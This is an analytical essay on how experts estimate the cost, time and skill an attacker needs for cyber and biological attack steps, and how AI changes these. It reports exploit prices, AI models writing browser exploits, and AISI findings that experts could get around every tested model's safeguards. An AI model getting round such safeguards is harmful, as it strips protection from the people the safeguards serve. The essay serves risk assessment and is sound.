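Analysts can look up the prices of exploits instead of asking experts. Brokers buy exploits from developers, sell them mostly to governments, and publish what they will pay. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024 and up to $3 million for Chrome browser exploits. These prices are for exclusive, working tools, not just for knowledge of a flaw. Halstead and Righetti report that Crowdfense's highest offer has risen from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million, an increase that many experts attribute to better-protected products. Halstead and Righetti estimate that an elite exploit is worth roughly $10 million.

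Producing an exploit may cost far less than buying one. At $2,000 a day, the median of 22 days that Ablon and Bogart found for developing an exploit would come to $44,000, less than 1% of $5 million. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since iPhones are unusually hard targets and the 22 days exclude the time spent finding the flaw. But Ablon and Bogart, as quoted by Threatpost, also attribute high prices to test equipment, the work of keeping an exploit usable on several versions of a product, and a premium for scarce goods in high demand. If AI let many more people make exploits, that premium could disappear and prices could fall much faster than the cost of labour.

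Prices can also be far too low. In 2016, the Shadow Brokers tried to auction their stolen NSA tools for $560 million and received bids of about $1,000. Halstead and Righetti explain that bidders did not know exactly what they would get, could not recover their money if they lost the auction, and doubted that the sellers would deliver. Milder forms of this problem affect the whole market. Buyers often cannot test an exploit before paying, because testing it would reveal the secret. They therefore pay less for all exploits, and the developers of good ones may stop selling.

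Different buyers may also pay different prices for similar tools. According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, middlemen with government connections raise costs in the market that serves the United States and its closest allies, and US agencies insist on very high accuracy, trust and stealth. A criminal who needs a tool to work only once may accept a cheaper one.

### What a cost leaves out

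Buying something can expose the attacker. The Shadow Brokers' auction was so public that any buyer would have attracted the authorities' attention. Smeets, in *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, adds that a broker may resell an exploit even after promising exclusivity, so the buyer has a reason to use it quickly. These risks are smaller when the buyer and seller have dealt with each other many times. An intelligence agency may have such relationships, but a first-time attacker does not.

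An attacker who already has a tool can still lose something by using it. Halstead and Righetti think that Russia could probably make its own elite exploits in 2017 and that North Korea was less likely to be able to. They are unsure why the two worms used the leaked NSA exploits. The attackers may have had no elite exploits of their own, or they may have been saving them for espionage, because an exploit loses much of its value once a worm has revealed it. The leaked exploits were about to lose their value anyway, so the attackers gave up very little by using them. If they were saving their own exploits, an estimate of production cost would leave out the loss of value that mattered to them.

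Some know-how has no price. A beginner at making telescope mirrors can buy a book and a kit, but needs practice to judge when to stop polishing. He could hire an experienced mirror maker, but an attacker would have to find a specialist willing to help with a crime and trust that person to keep quiet. If nobody will sell the skill, an expert who has to state its cost may simply pick a very large number, which the analyst could mistake for a price that a rich attacker can pay.

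A cost estimate also doesn't show how likely an attacker is to fail. Suppose one step always succeeds for $50,000, while another costs $5,000 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time. Both cost $50,000 on average. An attacker with $20,000 can't complete the first but has a 34% chance of completing the second. An attacker with $100,000 is certain to complete the first but has a 12% chance of failing at the second. As with time, the elicitor can instead ask for the cost at which a stated share of attackers would finish the step.

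### How quickly a dollar estimate ages

When AI does part of the work, its falling price soon makes a cost estimate out of date. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

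At that rate, the price halves about every three months, which is roughly how long a modest three-round elicitation takes. An estimate could be double the actual price by the time the analyst publishes it. A step that needs $10,000 of computing today would need about $770 in a year and $59 in two years. If the step also needs $10,000 of human work, its total cost would fall from $20,000 to about $10,800 in the first year and hardly at all in the second.

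Prices fall fastest for abilities that AI has only just gained, which are often the ones that worry safety teams. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 66% per quarter at first, slowing to 32% per quarter after two years. At the initial rate, a newly possible task would become almost nine times cheaper in two quarters.

Other measures give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the quality-adjusted list prices of AI models roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to offset the lower price per token. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. For a step of fixed difficulty, Roodman and Bye's approach seems closest to an attacker's situation, since the attacker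 can choose the cheapest system that is good enough. But a benchmark score leaves out the human work of checking results and dealing with failed runs.

New abilities can lower costs more abruptly than falling prices do. In early 2026, Anthropic spent roughly $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Claude Opus 4.6 write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Halstead and Righetti report that two worked, and only in a test environment without some of the usual protections. That is about $2,000 per working exploit. Claude Mythos later produced working exploits 181 times for the same flaws. Even if its attempts cost ten times as much in total, each success would have cost about $220.

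A cost estimate stays useful for longer if the elicitor asks experts to estimate days of work, amounts of computing and purchases separately, and records the date and the prices used. The analyst can then update the prices without consulting the experts again. Rodriguez and colleagues' study already separates labour from other expenses, so anyone with the original answers could replace the $500,000 salary with a criminal's income. New experts would still have to revise the quantities when a better model needs less computing or can do work that used to take a specialist ten days.

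## The case for asking what skill a step requires

The main argument for asking experts to name the least skilled actor who could complete a step is that a government may worry less about an intelligence agency saving 20% on an operation than about a student gaining an ability that only specialists used to have. If AI let 100,000 students complete a step that only 100 specialists could complete before, the specialists' own costs and times might not change, and an estimate of either would miss the increase in capable people. Safety policies also often refer to novices, so estimates of skill can be applied to them with little conversion.

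### Three scales of skill

The expert needs a scale from which to choose a level. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) sorts computer security tasks by the experience a human would need for them. The standards body OASIS (2025) maintains a scale of attackers' sophistication as part of STIX, a format for sharing information about threats. Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, built a matrix of eight threat levels in *Categorizing Threat*.

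| Scale | What it ranks | Levels | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's task levels | Tasks | Four, from novice to expert; apprentice tasks need under a year of experience, expert tasks typically over ten | Not included |
| OASIS's sophistication levels | Attackers | Seven: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator, strategic | Recorded separately |
| Duggan and colleagues' threat matrix | Groups | Eight overall, with low, medium or high knowledge of computers and of physical systems | People and time count towards the level; money does not |

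Years of experience are the easiest of these to check against a real person, but sources give different thresholds. AISI describes expert tasks as typically requiring over ten years, while the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives "up to 10 years", which would include much less experienced people. Ten years of defending company networks may also be little help with a step that needs a different speciality.

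The STIX scale can describe a brilliant specialist with $500, an attacker who does not fit RAND's tiers. OASIS separates skill from resources because a highly skilled attacker may have very little money, while an unskilled one may have the backing of a crime ring. But skill itself has more than one dimension. In 2016, members of the OASIS committee discussed a draft that ranked an "architect", who can design the infrastructure for an attack, one level below a "specialist" with very specialised skills. Some steps need the architect and others the specialist, so neither is simply more skilled.

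The Sandia matrix has a similar problem. Level 1 groups are the most capable, but Level 2 groups have only medium knowledge of computers, while groups at Levels 3 and 4 have high knowledge. If a step needs high knowledge, groups at Levels 1, 3 and 4 could complete it but Level 2 groups could not. An expert asked for the lowest level that could complete the step would answer Level 4, and a reader would wrongly assume that Level 2 groups could complete it too.

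### Levels can be ranked but not averaged

Skill levels form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but the gaps between them have no fixed size. The result of adding or averaging them therefore depends on which numbers the analyst assigns to the levels.

Suppose a scale has four levels: no experience, one year, three years and ten years. Two experts judge Step A, and both choose three years. For Step B, one expert chooses no experience and the other chooses ten years. If the analyst numbers the levels from 1 to 4, the averages are 3 for Step A and 2.5 for Step B, so A looks harder. If the analyst averages the years instead, the results are 3 and 5, and B looks harder. Years are a real quantity, unlike the level numbers, but the tenth year of practice probably adds less skill than the first, so averaging years doesn't measure average skill either.

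The analyst can safely report the median level or count how many experts chose each level. The counts are more useful for Step B, where the two experts disagree completely. Uplift is harder to express, because drops of one level can have very different effects. Lowering the requirement from ten years to three might let some more professionals complete the step, while lowering it from one year to none might let almost everyone complete it. McQueen and colleagues could use their four skill levels in a formula only because they attached numbers to each level, such as the share of flaws an attacker can exploit.

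### Adding points for skill, time and equipment

One response to these limits is to ask for several measures and combine them. Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, has done this for years. Evaluators using its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) give an attack points for five factors and add them up. The total is the "attack potential" that an attacker needs. EU certification currently uses this method, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) for that certification.

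The table works through an invented attack that takes one expert three weeks.

| Factor | Points available | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | From 0 for up to a day to 19 for over six months | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Restricted | 3 |
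| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | | 21 |

A total of up to 9 is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. This attack therefore requires High attack potential, and a product vulnerable to it fails the strictest of the five assurance levels. If an AI system let a merely proficient person do the expert's part in the same three weeks, the total would drop to 18 and the rating to Moderate. This gives the analyst a single measure of uplift that covers skill, time and equipment.

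Common Criteria warns that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Its own example is hard to reproduce. In it, a layman with easy access could guess a numerical passcode in an average of 42 hours. Common Criteria gives a total of 1, although its table assigns one point for a time between a day and a week and another for easy access. It then rates the passcode below Basic, although Basic starts at 0.

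### Equal totals and different attackers

Adding points assumes that more of one factor can make up for less of another. In the official table, an expert scores three points more than a proficient person, and two months scores three points more than one month. An attack that takes an expert a month therefore scores the same as one that takes a proficient person two months. The score may be a fair measure of overall effort, but it doesn't show that a proficient person could complete the first attack in two months, or at all.

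For a policy about novices, the totals can even rank attacks in the wrong order. If all other factors score zero, an attack that needs experts in several fields for one day scores 8 and is rated Basic, while one that a layman can complete in three months scores 10 and is rated Enhanced-Basic. By this method the second attack is harder, even though far more people could carry it out.

The points for elapsed time also stop increasing after six months. If a layman with ordinary equipment and unlimited access needed 50 years, the attack would score 19 and be rated only Moderate. The smartcard version of the method has an additional answer for such cases, which GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, lists as "not practical". The general method has a similar exception for the window of opportunity. If the attacker cannot get access for long enough, the evaluator rules out the attack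 regardless of the points for other factors. Many attack steps probably also require a skill that no amount of time or equipment can replace.

The smartcard version, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), also separates two kinds of difficulty that matter for AI. Evaluators score the work of finding an attack and the work of repeating it separately, then add the two scores. Once somebody has published a script for the attack, later attackers need only the skill to repeat it, as happened with worms after the Shadow Brokers leak. A single total would overstate the skill those attackers need, so an elicitor should ask about the two kinds of work separately and not add the answers.

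Common Criteria's basic points leave out the probability of success, though an evaluator can justify a different rating if an attack relies on unlikely chance events. The method also has no rule for combining several weaknesses into one score. Common Criteria cautions that weaknesses with high individual ratings may deserve a lower rating together, because one can make another easier to exploit, and GlobalPlatform notes that the method does not really consider attacks in several parts.

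### Reporting difficulty, cost and time side by side

The Generation IV International Forum, in which governments cooperate on new reactor designs, wanted to compare how well designs would resist a state that tried to use them to obtain material for weapons. Its *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) has six measures for this purpose, which the nuclear specialists chose not to add together. Three of them correspond to quantities in this debate. The table gives the suggested ranges for these three, though analysts may choose other ranges.

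| Rating | Technical difficulty (probability of failure) | Cost (share of annual military budget) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–5% | 0–5% | Up to 3 months |
| Low | 5–25% | 5–25% | 3 months to 1 year |
| Medium | 25–75% | 25–75% | 1 to 10 years |
| High | 75–95% | 75–100% | 10 to 30 years |
| Very high | 95–100% | Over 100% | Over 30 years |

The other three measures are the type of nuclear material, the probability that inspectors detect the activity, and how efficiently inspectors use their resources. Experts judge technical difficulty as the probability that a state with stated capabilities will fail for technical reasons, so the same step can be very difficult for one state and easy for another. Each measure also has its own rule for combining steps into a whole pathway. Analysts calculate the pathway's probability of failure from those of its steps, add up the costs, and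 add up the times, allowing for steps that can run in parallel.

The Generation IV International Forum rejected weights because they would require strong and possibly wrong assumptions about a state's priorities. Analysts instead compare pathways measure by measure. In the method's illustrative example, Pathways 1 and 2 both have low technical difficulty and very low cost, but Pathway 1 takes less time, so it is easier on these three measures whatever weight time is given. Pathway 4 has very low technical difficulty, but costs more and takes longer than Pathway 1. Ranking Pathways 1 and 4 requires deciding how much money and time a lower risk of failure is worth to the state.

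Reporting each measure separately is less misleading than a point total, but it leaves readers to weigh the measures against each other more often, since each added measure makes it less likely that one pathway is easier on all of them. It also requires more estimates from experts. Each expert in SaferAI's ransomware model already had to give 50 estimates of one quantity, and asking for difficulty, cost and time would have meant 150.

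The three answers may also be inconsistent with each other. The method defines time as the minimum needed, and its cost measure starts from the minimum cost of the necessary infrastructure. An expert could picture a slow, cheap plan when estimating cost and a fast, expensive one when estimating time, and no state could then achieve both estimates. An elicitor can avoid this by asking experts to settle on one plan first and estimate all three measures for it.

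### What "could complete" hides

The question "Who is the least skilled actor who could complete this step?" has no clear answer unless it specifies a budget and a probability of success. Duggan and colleagues point out that even a group at their lowest level might achieve what the most capable group can, through luck, good timing or an unprotected target. If "could" is taken literally, almost every step is possible for a novice.

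Suppose 8% of people who have never made a telescope mirror would finish one within six months on a budget of $1,000. The share is 30% among people who have made one mirror, 55% among those who have made five, and 90% among those who have made twenty. Three experts who agree on these figures may still give different answers when asked how much experience someone needs before they "could" make the mirror. An expert who takes "could" to mean a 5% chance will answer that no experience is needed, one who takes it to mean a 50% chance will answer five mirrors, and one who takes it to mean an 80% chance will answer twenty.

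Even when the question states a probability of success, the answer can miss a large change. If better instructions raised the share of complete beginners who finish from 8% to 25% and changed nothing else, the skill required for a 50% chance of success would still be five mirrors. But if 1,000 beginners and 20 veterans each tried to make one, the number of beginners who finish would rise from 80 to 250, compared with 18 veterans. An analyst interested in novices should therefore ask experts for the probability that a novice succeeds, and perhaps for the same probability at two or three other skill levels.

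### Teams, hired experts and hands-on skill

Members of a team can have different levels of skill, and Common Criteria normally uses the highest level that any part of the attack needs. Several proficient people still count as proficient, and the level for multiple experts applies only when an attack needs experts in clearly different fields. This rule works for deciding who must be on the team, but it assigns the same level to a step that needs an expert for a month and one that needs a month of routine work and an hour of an expert's advice. AI may be able to replace the hour of advice long before it can replace the month of expert work. Asking for the hours of work at each skill level would distinguish the two steps.

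STIX's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, an older version of the sophistication scale, defines a novice as someone who probably needs help from a more skilled attacker. By that definition, a novice with a helper, which can be a capable AI system, is a very different actor from a novice working alone.

Attackers can also pay for skill. The STIX standard has a category for hackers-for-hire and separate roles for people who fund attacks, direct them and write the malware. Duggan and colleagues exclude any proficiency that a group buys from outside. They treat money as something that can strengthen a group without changing its level, because the value of currency changes over time. Their rule measures only what the group itself knows, but it would be misleading for ransomware, where a criminal with little skill can rent most of what an attack needs. A question about skill should therefore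 specify whether the actor can hire people.

Duggan and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical proficiency. Their medium level combines strong practical knowledge with little or moderate theory, but they have no level for someone with excellent theory and no practice. A beginner in laboratory work could become roughly that kind of person with an AI system's help.

### Evidence on whether AI helps novices or experts

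In AISI's trends report, AI models completed apprentice-level computer security tasks about half the time in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. These levels describe how much experience a human would need to do the tasks without AI. They don't show how much skill a person needs to get the result from the model, and both novices and experts could benefit.

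In RAND's tests, Claude Code solved the harder challenges that people using chatbots had almost never solved. This is good evidence that the work itself now needs much less human skill. It is weaker evidence about what novices can do, because the researchers ran the system, and a novice might not have recognised when a process was stuck.

Getting around a model's safeguards can also require skill. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get around the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. It still found weaknesses in every system it tested. For an attacker who depends on a well-protected model, getting past the safeguards may become the step that requires the most skill, even if the model can do every later step.

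In biology, AISI found that non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in the success rate depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group had succeeded, about 34% would have succeeded with AI. If 1% had succeeded, the figure with AI would be about 4.5%.

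This result shows that AI lowered the skill needed for written work, but not that the same people could carry out the protocol. AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-generated protocols were feasible, but that doesn't establish whether a beginner could carry them out. AISI also reported that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping with problems during laboratory work. Such help might reduce the gap between knowledge and practice, but only a laboratory trial with beginners can measure by how much.

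Another of AISI's examples looks more like help for people who already have the skill. AISI estimated that AI might shorten the design of plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering, from weeks to days. The models of the time could find the necessary information but struggled to complete a design. A specialist could have finished the work and saved time, while a beginner might have been left with an unusable design. As models get better at completing designs, beginners could become able to do the task too.

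AI's effects on time and on required skill are also hard to separate when attackers have a deadline. Suppose a skilled attacker needs two months for a step, a novice needs nine, and the deadline is six months away. An AI system that doubles both attackers' speed lets the novice finish in four and a half months. An expert asked about time would report that AI halves it, and one asked about skill would report that a novice can now do the step, but both would be describing the same change. Extra speed would not help a novice who could never have finished, so the elicitor should also ask how many of 100 novices would ever finish, with and without AI.

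## Which quantities experts estimate more accurately

Experts agree more closely about probabilities of success than about numbers of attackers or amounts of harm, but their probabilities aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Suppose three experts estimate that a beginner will take 20, 21 and 22 weeks to make a telescope mirror, and each is 90% confident in a range of 18 to 24 weeks. If the beginner takes 40 weeks, all three estimates were inaccurate despite their close agreement, and none of the ranges contained the true value. Ranges of 5 to 60 weeks would have contained it, but the estimates would have been just as inaccurate. One task is enough to check the accuracy of an estimate, but checking calibration takes many tasks, because it means seeing whether about nine in ten of the ranges an expert gives with 90% confidence contain the true value.

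Most of the evidence on attack steps is about agreement, because analysts can measure it without knowing the right answers.

### How closely SaferAI's experts agreed

Some of the ten factors in SaferAI's ransomware study were probabilities that the attacker completes a tactic. Others, such as the number of criminal groups, their attempts per year and the damage from each attack, had no upper limit. Murray and colleagues found that the nine experts' estimates of AI's effect varied far more for the factors without a limit than for the probabilities. The spread for the factors without a limit also grew as the experts considered AI systems that could solve harder benchmark tasks, while the spread for the probabilities stayed about the same.

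Murray and colleagues caution that a ceiling may explain both results. A probability cannot exceed 1, so experts who disagree strongly about a very capable AI system may still give similar numbers. For example, if one expert says 80% and another says 90%, their odds of success differ by a factor of 2.25 (4 to 1 versus 9 to 1), and the first expects twice as many failures as the second.

Suppose four experts answer 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 15% of their average. Converted into odds, the same answers become 1.5, 2.3, 4 and 9, and the standard deviation is 69% of the average, even though the experts' beliefs haven't changed. Small probabilities have a similar problem, since 1% and 2% are only one percentage point apart but imply an average of 100 and 50 attempts per success. Some of the extra disagreement about counts may therefore come from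 the scale and not from what the experts know.

SaferAI also showed the experts a baseline value for every factor, which probably brought their answers closer together, though not in every case. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking it into account, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people who know they are outliers arguably should. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges much more than others. This check doesn't test calibration, because the whole group could be far from the truth.

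Even estimates of a single probability can differ a lot. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's pilot, which asked experts for the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malware with AI's help. All the experts knew that the assumed chance without AI was 25%. They worked in two separate groups, and Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. SaferAI also excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

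Agreement among experts is hard to interpret when they understand the question differently. In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team wrote that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently, though narrow questions make a consensus easier to reach. A critic replied that easier consensus was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that disagreement doesn't show up in the analyst's model.

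### Experts simulated by language models

SaferAI simulated experts by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of the other quantities were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%. The human experts also expected AI to increase total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

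Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with two other 2025 models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Again, both models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. The table gives the final medians for the most capable AI system the experts considered.

| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
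| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two medians gives 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. The models' written reasons do not explain the gap. Both sets of reasons include limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but the models' estimates of how many more groups there would be are very different.

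One disagreement between the human and simulated experts came from the wording of the ransom question. The experts' worksheet said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000 when they estimated the ransom in AI-assisted attacks. Four of the five simulated experts on each model started from 30% of that amount, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they meant the average among victims who pay, every simulated expert's estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000.

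With the original wording, the second round made the Opus 4.1 panel's answers worse by bringing them closer to agreement on the wrong quantity. Only one of the simulated experts had started from $550,000, and it estimated $575,000 for the least capable system. When told that this was unusually high, it lowered the estimate to $275,000.

Agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task at first, and by only 0.5 points after seeing a summary of each other's answers. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards. An analyst who used only one model could easily mistake the almost perfect agreement for certainty.

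Lorenz and Fritz also tested accuracy by hiding one AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark and asking the simulated experts to predict it from the other agents' results. The average error of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on the three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average success rate. But the simulated experts' ranges of plausible values were often too narrow, containing the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

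This task is easier than estimating an attacker's chance of success, because the models had similar agents' results on the same benchmark. The task also covered only success rates, so it cannot show whether the models would predict times or costs any better.

### Whether agreement is a sign of accuracy

*Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) compares experts' agreement with their calibration in four surveys on computer security, with 271 respondents in total. Calibration is how well an expert's estimates match actual observations. Experts closer to the consensus tended to be better calibrated, with an average correlation of 0.407. Neither experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated significantly with calibration.

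A correlation of 0.407 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in calibration between experts. It also describes differences between experts, not between quantities. An expert near the consensus may be more reliable than an outlier on the same question, but that doesn't show that experts are more accurate about the quantity they agree on most.

The result affects how analysts should combine experts' answers, since there is little support for giving more weight to experts with long careers or great confidence. Cooke's classical method instead weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) used this method to combine experts' estimates for attacks that exploit a software flaw to run the attacker's own code on another machine. The estimated success rates ranged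 from 15% to 67% across 16 scenarios for attacks on servers, and from 43% to 67% across eight scenarios for attacks on users' machines.

Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, questioned participants in a cyber defence exercise about the same kind of attack. The 15 experts who completed the questionnaire thought access to the target mattered most. They did not consider one form of memory protection significant, presumably because the exercise network lacked two other protections that normally accompany it. Experts can take such details into account when asked about a network they know, but have to guess them when asked about "a company network". The figures in both papers are still judgments, and checking whether a success rate of 67% is right would require a record of real attempts.

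In another study, experts agreed less about probability than about severity. Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg, in *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, asked 14 researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency to rate the severity of 23 threats to a fictional financial company, and their probability over the next year, from 1 to 5. Karlzén and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. With ordinary written descriptions of the threats, the 95% confidence interval for a single rater was 0.34 to 0.66 for severity and 0.06 to 0.28 for probability.

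This seems to contradict SaferAI's result, but the scale affects this result too. The raters put 79% of their probability ratings in the lowest two categories, which cover 0% to 5%. The intraclass correlation compares the differences between threats with the differences between raters, so if nearly all threats get a 1 or a 2, it can be low even when raters are rarely more than one category apart. The scale may therefore have made agreement on probability look worse than it was. In SaferAI's study, the limit on probabilities may have had the opposite effect, making disagreement look smaller than it was. The raters also scored severity only from 1 to 5, so the study does not show that people would agree on a loss in dollars.

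### Forecasts tested against a laboratory trial

Forecasts of a biology trial can be compared with its actual outcome. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*) asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each group would complete all three core tasks.

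| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The actual percentages are imprecise because only five of 76 people succeeded in the internet group and four of 77 in the AI group. The true success rates could plausibly be about 2% to 15% for the internet group and 1% to 13% for the AI group. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group could have been right, but the forecast of 27% for the AI group was clearly too high. As a group, the forecasters were much worse at estimating uplift than at estimating the baseline.

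The virologists did worst, although they knew the most about the work. Parry and colleagues found that the three groups' ranking held up fairly well when they resampled the data, but the differences were not statistically significant. Superforecasters are not always more accurate than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics.

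The forecasts may have been high partly because people expected too much of the AI models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the mid-2025 models often gave the participants wrong advice, while 2026 models do better. But poor advice cannot explain why the virologists also overestimated how well the internet group would do. They probably also underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. An elicitor could separate these errors by asking how often the AI system's advice is right, and then how many novices would succeed if all of it were right.

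Hong and colleagues measured the same tasks in several ways, including success rate, time and number of attempts. For growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier (P = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts. Time and attempts did not differ significantly between the groups for the other tasks or for the three core tasks together.

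Part of the six-day difference comes from more people in the AI group succeeding at all, because the calculation counts time up to the end of the trial for people who never succeeded. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat the figure as a measure of overall efficiency, not of speed on one task.

About 94% of participants never finished all three core tasks, so the only usable estimate of time would have been when the first 5% would finish.

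### Estimates of time and cost

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work took longer in the past. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students predicted they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but took 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

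Buehler, Griffin and Ross also found that people tended to overestimate how long someone else would take to finish a task. An expert estimating the time for an attack step could err in either direction. A penetration tester who imagines doing the step herself may give a time that is too short even for her, and a novice would take longer still. If she instead pictures a clumsy beginner, her estimate may be too long. Both errors should shrink if she first looks up how long similar jobs took. The students' optimistic bias disappeared when they had to connect their past experience with the current task.

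The ranges experts give for time are also often too narrow. Research on software projects by Magne Jørgensen and colleagues found that when developers were 90% sure of a range, it contained the actual effort only about 60% to 70% of the time. The developers' ranges hardly changed when researchers asked for a different confidence level, which suggests that people do not know how wide a 90% range should be.

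It can help to let the expert choose the range and then state her confidence in it, as Murray and colleagues do with the IDEA protocol to reduce overconfidence. To get a better estimate of time, an elicitor can also fix the limit and ask for a probability, such as how likely the work is to take more than twice as long as the best guess.

Cost estimates have these same errors wherever labour is a large part of the cost. If an expert estimates 34 days for work that takes 56, the estimated labour cost will be about 40% too low at any salary. Purchases such as equipment are easier to check against a price list, which is another reason to ask about them separately.

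### Asking how many of 100 would succeed

The main support for the wording "how many of 100 such actors would succeed?" comes from research on how people reason with statistics. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out how likely a patient with a positive test is to have the disease. People answered about 16% correctly when the problems gave percentages, and about 46% when they gave counts of people. However, these problems included all the necessary numbers, and people only had to combine them, while an expert asked about an attack step usually has no such numbers.

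An earlier experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues is closer to the expert's situation. People who answered quiz questions were too confident that each answer was right. When they estimated how many of their last 50 answers were right, the overconfidence disappeared. Thinking about a whole set may remind people of cases that went badly. For an attack step, picturing 100 actors could similarly remind an expert of those who give up or make a basic mistake.

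For the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what percentage of a real group would succeed, which is almost the same as asking how many of 100 would. Most of the forecasts were still too high, because the clearer question could not make up for what the forecasters did not know about the AI models and the novices.

### A study that would compare the quantities

None of these studies asked the same experts to estimate several quantities for the same attack steps and then compared the estimates with what happened. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good model for such a study, because they recorded success, time and attempts for the same people. Researchers could choose about 20 harmless tasks that resemble attack steps, recruit participants with several levels of experience, and record how long they work, how much they spend and how often they fail. Before the trial,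 experts would estimate each quantity for every task, in random order and some weeks apart, so that they don't calculate one answer from another.

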